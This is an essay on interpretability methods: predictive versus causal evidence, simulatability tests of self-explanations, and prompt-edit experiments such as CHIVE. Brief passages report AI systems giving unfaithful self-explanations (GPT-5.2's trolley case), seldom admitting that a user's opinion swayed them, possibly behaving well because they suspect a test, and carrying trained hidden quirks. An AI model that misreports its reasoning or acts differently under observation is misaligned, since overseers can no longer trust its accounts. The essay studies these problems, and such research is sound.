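These figures assume that the observer learns the new frequencies. A clerk who continues to predict a 90% chance of approval for high savings and 10% for low savings does worse. At 50% agreement, this clerk's average log loss is 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who ignores savings and always predicts 50%. Using the old rule is worse than ignoring savings once agreement falls below about 73%. If agreement fell to 10%, savings would again provide 0.531 bits of information, but the old rule would be wrong 90% of the time.

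Interventional Shapley values can also drift because they compare an applicant with the average. If the share of applicants with high income rises from 50% to 80%, income's interventional score for an approved applicant falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A change in either kind of Shapley value is therefore weak evidence that someone has changed the model.

A better check is to store a set of inputs and edits and run them through the model at regular intervals. If the model has no randomness, different outputs mean that the model has changed. To check whether the population has changed, the bank can recompute predictive relevance on recent applications. This second check can't replace the first, because a new version of the model that differs only on very rare combinations of feature values would leave the relevance scores unchanged. The bank might not notice the difference until such applications began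 to arrive.

### Do claims based on prediction need causal support?

Researchers who study the insides of language models face similar problems with activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Both notions apply to activations, even though they aren't input features. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that uses activations to predict something, such as whether the model will refuse a request. An accurate probe shows that the activations have predictive relevance. To measure sensitivity, researchers replace the activations and observe the output.

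Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often have one kind of evidence and make claims that need another. They use Judea Pearl's distinction between associations, interventions and counterfactuals:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict refusal | An observer can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
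| Replacing activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | The effect will also occur with new kinds of prompt |
| On one prompt, different activations would have caused a refusal | A claim about that prompt | A claim about other prompts |

A review of 186 claims from 50 papers found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. The figure is uncertain because the classification relied on language models, and the share ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. The figure also depends on the meaning of a few verbs. The coding guide treats "encodes" as a strong claim about mechanism, while the review's checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association.

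Joshi and colleagues' main argument is about generalisation. Many different explanations may fit the data a researcher has tested equally well but make different predictions on new data. They cite probes that fail when the inputs change and edits to a model that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt. In the loan example, "high savings means approval" is a good rule only while savings are correlated with income, so someone who knows that the decision depends on income can tell when the rule will fail.

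One objection is that interpretability can be wholly practical. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who propose judging methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it depends on something that will still hold outside the test. The reply is sound for claims about untested conditions, but a predictive rule can be useful without causal support. A sailor can use a barometer without knowing anything about air pressure, and a bank can use a predictive rule if it keeps checking the rule against recent cases and stops using it when it fails. Relying on such checks works less well when the first failure would be a disaster.

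Joshi and colleagues don't demand causal evidence for every claim. One of their two examples of good practice is a paper on probes that monitor Google's Gemini models. The paper has purely associational evidence, but it claims only that the probes may be promising, and it reports where they fail to generalise.

Causal evidence doesn't guarantee generalisation either. If a bank requires both high income and high savings, editing the income field can change the decision only for applicants with high savings. If their share falls from 50% to 10%, the average effect of that edit falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the experiment that measured 0.5 was sound. Joshi and colleagues therefore also ask researchers to state the conditions under which an effect should carry over to new inputs. They haven't yet tested whether their framework can predict failures.

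## Predicting what language models will do

A bank's form lists features such as income and savings, but a prompt is text, so anyone who wants to know which parts of it matter to a language model's output must first decide what counts as a part. It could be a word, a sentence, a stated fact, an instruction or the order of a list. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) classifies the components and characteristics of real prompts from software. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) used a second model to divide each prompt into three pieces of information, then removed one piece at a time and measured how often the output changed. A different division could give different scores, just as listing savings twice changed the conditional Shapley values in the loan example.

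The size of the input parts also affects how much they help with prediction. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three language models answer questions about short passages and used a perturbation method to find which parts of each passage most influenced the answer. They then asked another model to predict each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly right predictions by 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word changed it by about 1 point at most, in either direction.

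Language models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The prediction target is often a rate, such as how many of 30 responses contain a certain mistake, and the sensitivity to an edit is the change in that rate. Researchers also have to define the behaviour being predicted. In one test in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the predictor is given only a prompt, such as a request for a joke, and picks which of four descriptions fits the response's opening words. The researchers find the right answer by sampling responses from the model.

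### Simulatability

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output, usually with the help of an explanation. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well people could predict a model's output when given anchors. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal made the test more systematic in 2020 by having people predict a model's behaviour first without explanations and then with them. The change in accuracy measured how much the explanations helped.

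The test is flawed if the explanation concerns the same output that the observer has to predict, because the explanation can give the answer away, as in "the review is negative because the plot is dull." Hase and other colleagues studied this leakage later in 2020. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces the human observer with a trained model and tries to avoid leakage by showing it only parts of the input, on the grounds that these contain no additional information. This may not be enough, because the choice of parts can itself encode the output.

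In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed counterfactual simulatability, in which an observer sees a model's answer to one question, with its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a different question. Because the questions differ, an explanation that only repeats the first answer is much less useful. But the second question can depend on information that the explanation doesn't contain. In one of their examples, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram. The second question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

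### How much self-explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the counterfactual test to 18 language models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They took records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and turned each record into a question with two possible answers. The test has four steps:

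1. The model answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. Another language model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation, and guesses how the model will answer a second question.
3. The predictor guesses again after seeing the explanation.
4. The model answers the second question.

The second question comes from the same dataset and differs from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. Mayne and colleagues objected to earlier tests that inserted random words or had a language model invent the changes, because the results were often irrelevant or incoherent. They also wanted more than one change so that the test would cover interactions between features. The test used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset.

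Their measure is normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10/0.30 = 0.33, so they remove a third of the errors. Like usable information, NSG depends on how well a particular observer can use the information it is given.

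Explanations helped for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The table shows six of the models, with accuracies averaged over the five predictors. The last column is the share of explanations after which every predictor guessed wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
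| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models gave the worst self-explanations, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, had the highest NSG.

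Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in the last column highly misleading. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. But the column probably overstates how often explanations mislead, because the predictors might have guessed wrong in some cases even without an explanation.

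Some errors come from randomness in the models' answers, which no explanation could remove. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always guessed the model's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

NSG also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made predictions worse. The features that most often changed an answer sometimes differed from the ones that models explained badly. In the breast cancer data, the degree of malignancy had the most influence on the answers, but highly misleading explanations were most strongly associated with changes to the radiation therapy feature.

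### A prediction test on edited inputs

The NSG test combines the two notions of importance. The predictor has to predict what happens to the output when one or two features change, which is a question about sensitivity. But the explanation is scored by how much it improves those predictions, and the changes are always from one real case to another, so the score depends on which combinations of features are common in the data.

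The loan example shows what can follow from this. Suppose the bank approves an applicant with high income and high savings and explains, falsely, that the reason was the savings. An observer who believes this will expect other decisions to follow savings. Of the thousand applications, 550 differ from this one in income, savings or both:

| Second application | Number | Decision | Prediction from the false explanation |
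|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, low savings | 450 | Rejected | Rejected |
| High income, low savings | 50 | Approved | Rejected |
| Low income, high savings | 50 | Rejected | Approved |

The observer is right about 450 of the 550, or 82%, although savings had no effect on any decision. If the second application can differ in only one field, the same observer is wrong every time. Allowing two changes lets the test cover interactions, but it also lets an explanation that names a proxy score well.

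The false explanation can look helpful or harmful, depending on what the observer would have guessed without it. It looks very useful compared with assuming that the decision never changes, which is right in 9% of cases, but harmful compared with assuming that all the other applicants fail, which is right in 91%.

The predictors had a similar habit. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. Part of the gain may therefore come from explanations reminding predictors of the reasons for the original answer, which makes them less likely to expect a new one.

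### People and models as predictors

The predictors in these tests are usually language models because studies with people are slow and expensive. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) compared language models with people as predictors. Hong and Roth used yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and altered each one in seven ways. Some alterations replaced a word with a related one or changed "all" to "some". For others, a language model wrote a new question.

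Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to the altered questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the altered question, but they could also lead people to abandon a correct guess because of a detail that made no difference to GPT-4.

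Language model predictors gained far more than people did. Averaged over the study's conditions, explanations raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions both people and models answered, their predictions agreed only about 60% of the time. A gain measured with a language model is therefore poor evidence of how much an explanation would help a person, at least on this kind of question.

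### Prediction from general knowledge

A predictor may succeed without using the explanation. If a model usually answers correctly, a predictor that works out the right answer will usually predict the model's answer too.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested how well predictors could guess the outputs of text classifiers, including one that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. The classifier was wrong in half of the chosen test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Predictors that received a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, scored above 70% on several datasets. They therefore matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors on those datasets, perhaps because the same texts are confusing for both. Adding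 explanations changed few predictions.

If researchers try to remedy this by hiding the class names, so that the predictor has to work out what "Class 0" means, explanations can score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only associated Class 0 with the word "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every other method that used concepts. They recommend including such a baseline, using several predictors and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes.

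Subtracting the accuracy without an explanation, as NSG does, removes whatever the predictor already knew how to use. It doesn't remove general knowledge that the explanation itself supplies. To measure that, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. If the gain came only from facts about the particular model, it should have disappeared. Most of it remained:

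| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Other models' explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. Similarly, in Hong and Roth's study of passages, Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and of predictions about other models by an average of 18.2 points.

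Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference was consistent, but it is a small part of the gain. The rest of the gain may also come from accurate explanations, since models that learned from similar data may decide by similar criteria, and an explanation from one can then be true of another. The objection matters most to an auditor looking for something unusual about one model, because an explanation that would fit any model can't reveal it.

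### Finding causes by editing prompts

Questions built from tables cover a narrow range of behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) try to explain what models do in ordinary conversations. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. A language model acting as investigator picks out unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and samples new responses after each edit. An independent judge checks how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

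In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code that contained a function, randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to max − 1 and then adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed max and min to a and b and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, it made the error in 1 of 30.

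Further edits showed that the names act together:

| Names in the function | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max and min | 87% |
| a and min | 17% |
| max and offset | 7% |
| a and b | 3% |

Either name alone produces few errors, but the two together produce many. With the neutral names as a baseline, the Shapley formula splits the total change of 84 points into 37 for "max" and 47 for "min". With samples of 30, that 10-point difference could be due to chance. Deleting all the surrounding code made no real difference, and adding a comment explaining what the two values do reduced the errors only to 73%.

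Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims for a predictor to judge. Each claim is that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the rest. The gap is useful because small samples are noisy. If a behaviour occurs half the time, an edit with no effect will appear to change its rate by more than 15 points in about a quarter of experiments with 30 responses each.

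### Reading activations

The claims can be used to test whether tools for looking inside a model help predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into features with short labels. The predictor always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of the tools up to five times.

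The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
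| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor. The tools did change some answers, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect", but the losses on true claims roughly cancelled out the gains on false ones.

To find out why, Karvonen and colleagues examined what the natural-language autoencoder produced for 479 true claims. The output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but it explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three claims (0.6%). Weaker hints were common, and they appeared more often for true claims than for false ones. Like savings in the loan example, these hints were informative but redundant. They gave a score of 0.60 by themselves, but adding them to a prediction from the conversation raised its score by only 0.001.

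The same kinds of tool helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk. Such a quirk tends to show up in the activations as a concept missing from the prompt, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the predictor can read it.

These results don't rule out causal information in the activations. Better tools might extract it, or extracting it might require access to the model's weights. The predictors also weren't allowed to change the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they had to predict. Nobody knows how high a predictor could score under that rule. Karvonen and colleagues kept only claims with a fairly concrete cause, but the tools didn't help on the unfiltered claims either.

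A broader limitation is that anyone who can query the model can try the edit instead of predicting its effect. The tools would be most valuable for questions that no clean edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Failure on easier questions suggests, but only indirectly, that the tools would struggle with these too.

### Training models to predict themselves

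Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit and trained it to say whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on experiments that the more capable Claude Opus had run, and Qwen3.5-397B on experiments it had run on itself.

Both models improved considerably, and on new claims their scores came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's, which had only read the conversations. The training also helped on a different kind of test, in which the prompt contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer, and the model has to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. The larger model still reported influences on its answers too rarely. After training, it identified only 11% of the cases in which a user's stated opinion had changed its verdict on a moral question, up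 from none.

To check whether the models were using inside knowledge, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. In this experiment, the models succeeded by learning general patterns in the target's behaviour, which another model can also learn.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Without training, the explanations didn't help predictors, whereas Mayne and colleagues had found gains. After training, they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. The results may differ because the tasks were different. A question built from a table has only a few features for an explanation to name, but almost anything in a long prompt could cause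 an odd response.

### Logs and randomised edits

Someone with a large log of prompts and responses can look for prompt features that predict a behaviour without running the model again. The difficulty is the familiar one of proxies. Suppose a chatbot adds a warning to see a doctor whenever a prompt mentions a symptom, and a log of 1,000 prompts looks like this:

| Prompt | Mentions a symptom | No symptom | Share with a warning |
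|---|---|---|---|
| States the user's age | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Doesn't state an age | 80 | 720 | 10% |

Whether a prompt states an age is a good predictor of whether the model gives a warning. But if an analyst edits each prompt to include or omit an age based on a coin toss, about 26% of prompts get a warning either way. As with the shuffled savings column in the loan example, age no longer predicts the warning on the edited prompts, though it still helps forecast warnings for real users.

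*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports associations of this kind for prompts that a program rewrites to improve a model's accuracy. Instructions to reason step by step were associated with accuracy 16 points lower on one set of arithmetic problems, 3 points higher on another and 9 points higher on puzzles about coin flips. The paper warns that these figures are not causal effects. For example, the program might add the instruction mainly to prompts that already perform badly. Even using the figures only for prediction would require a separate estimate for each kind of problem.

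Edits avoid this confusion because the analyst decides which prompts get them. CHIVE compares two batches of responses from the same model, so only the edit or chance can explain a difference between them. But the result applies to one prompt, and someone has to think of the edit first, though they can look through a log for ideas.

The measured effect of changing a fact in a prompt may depend on how the rest of the prompt is worded. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tests this with three language models that simulate people who inject drugs. The researchers changed the housing situation in each of 224 profiles, recorded whether each predicted outcome rose, fell or stayed the same, and repeated the experiment with a paraphrased prompt. For overdoses, the direction was the same under both prompts in every profile with DeepSeek v3.2, in 49% with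 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 32% with GPT-OSS-120B. A mismatch may mean only that there was a small change under one prompt and none under the other, rather than a reversal.

An analyst can guard against this by repeating the edit in different words. Karvonen and colleagues described each edit by its purpose, had another model redo it, and kept only the claims that held up, about 90% of them. This check excludes effects that depend on exact wording, even though a user's exact wording may have produced the behaviour.
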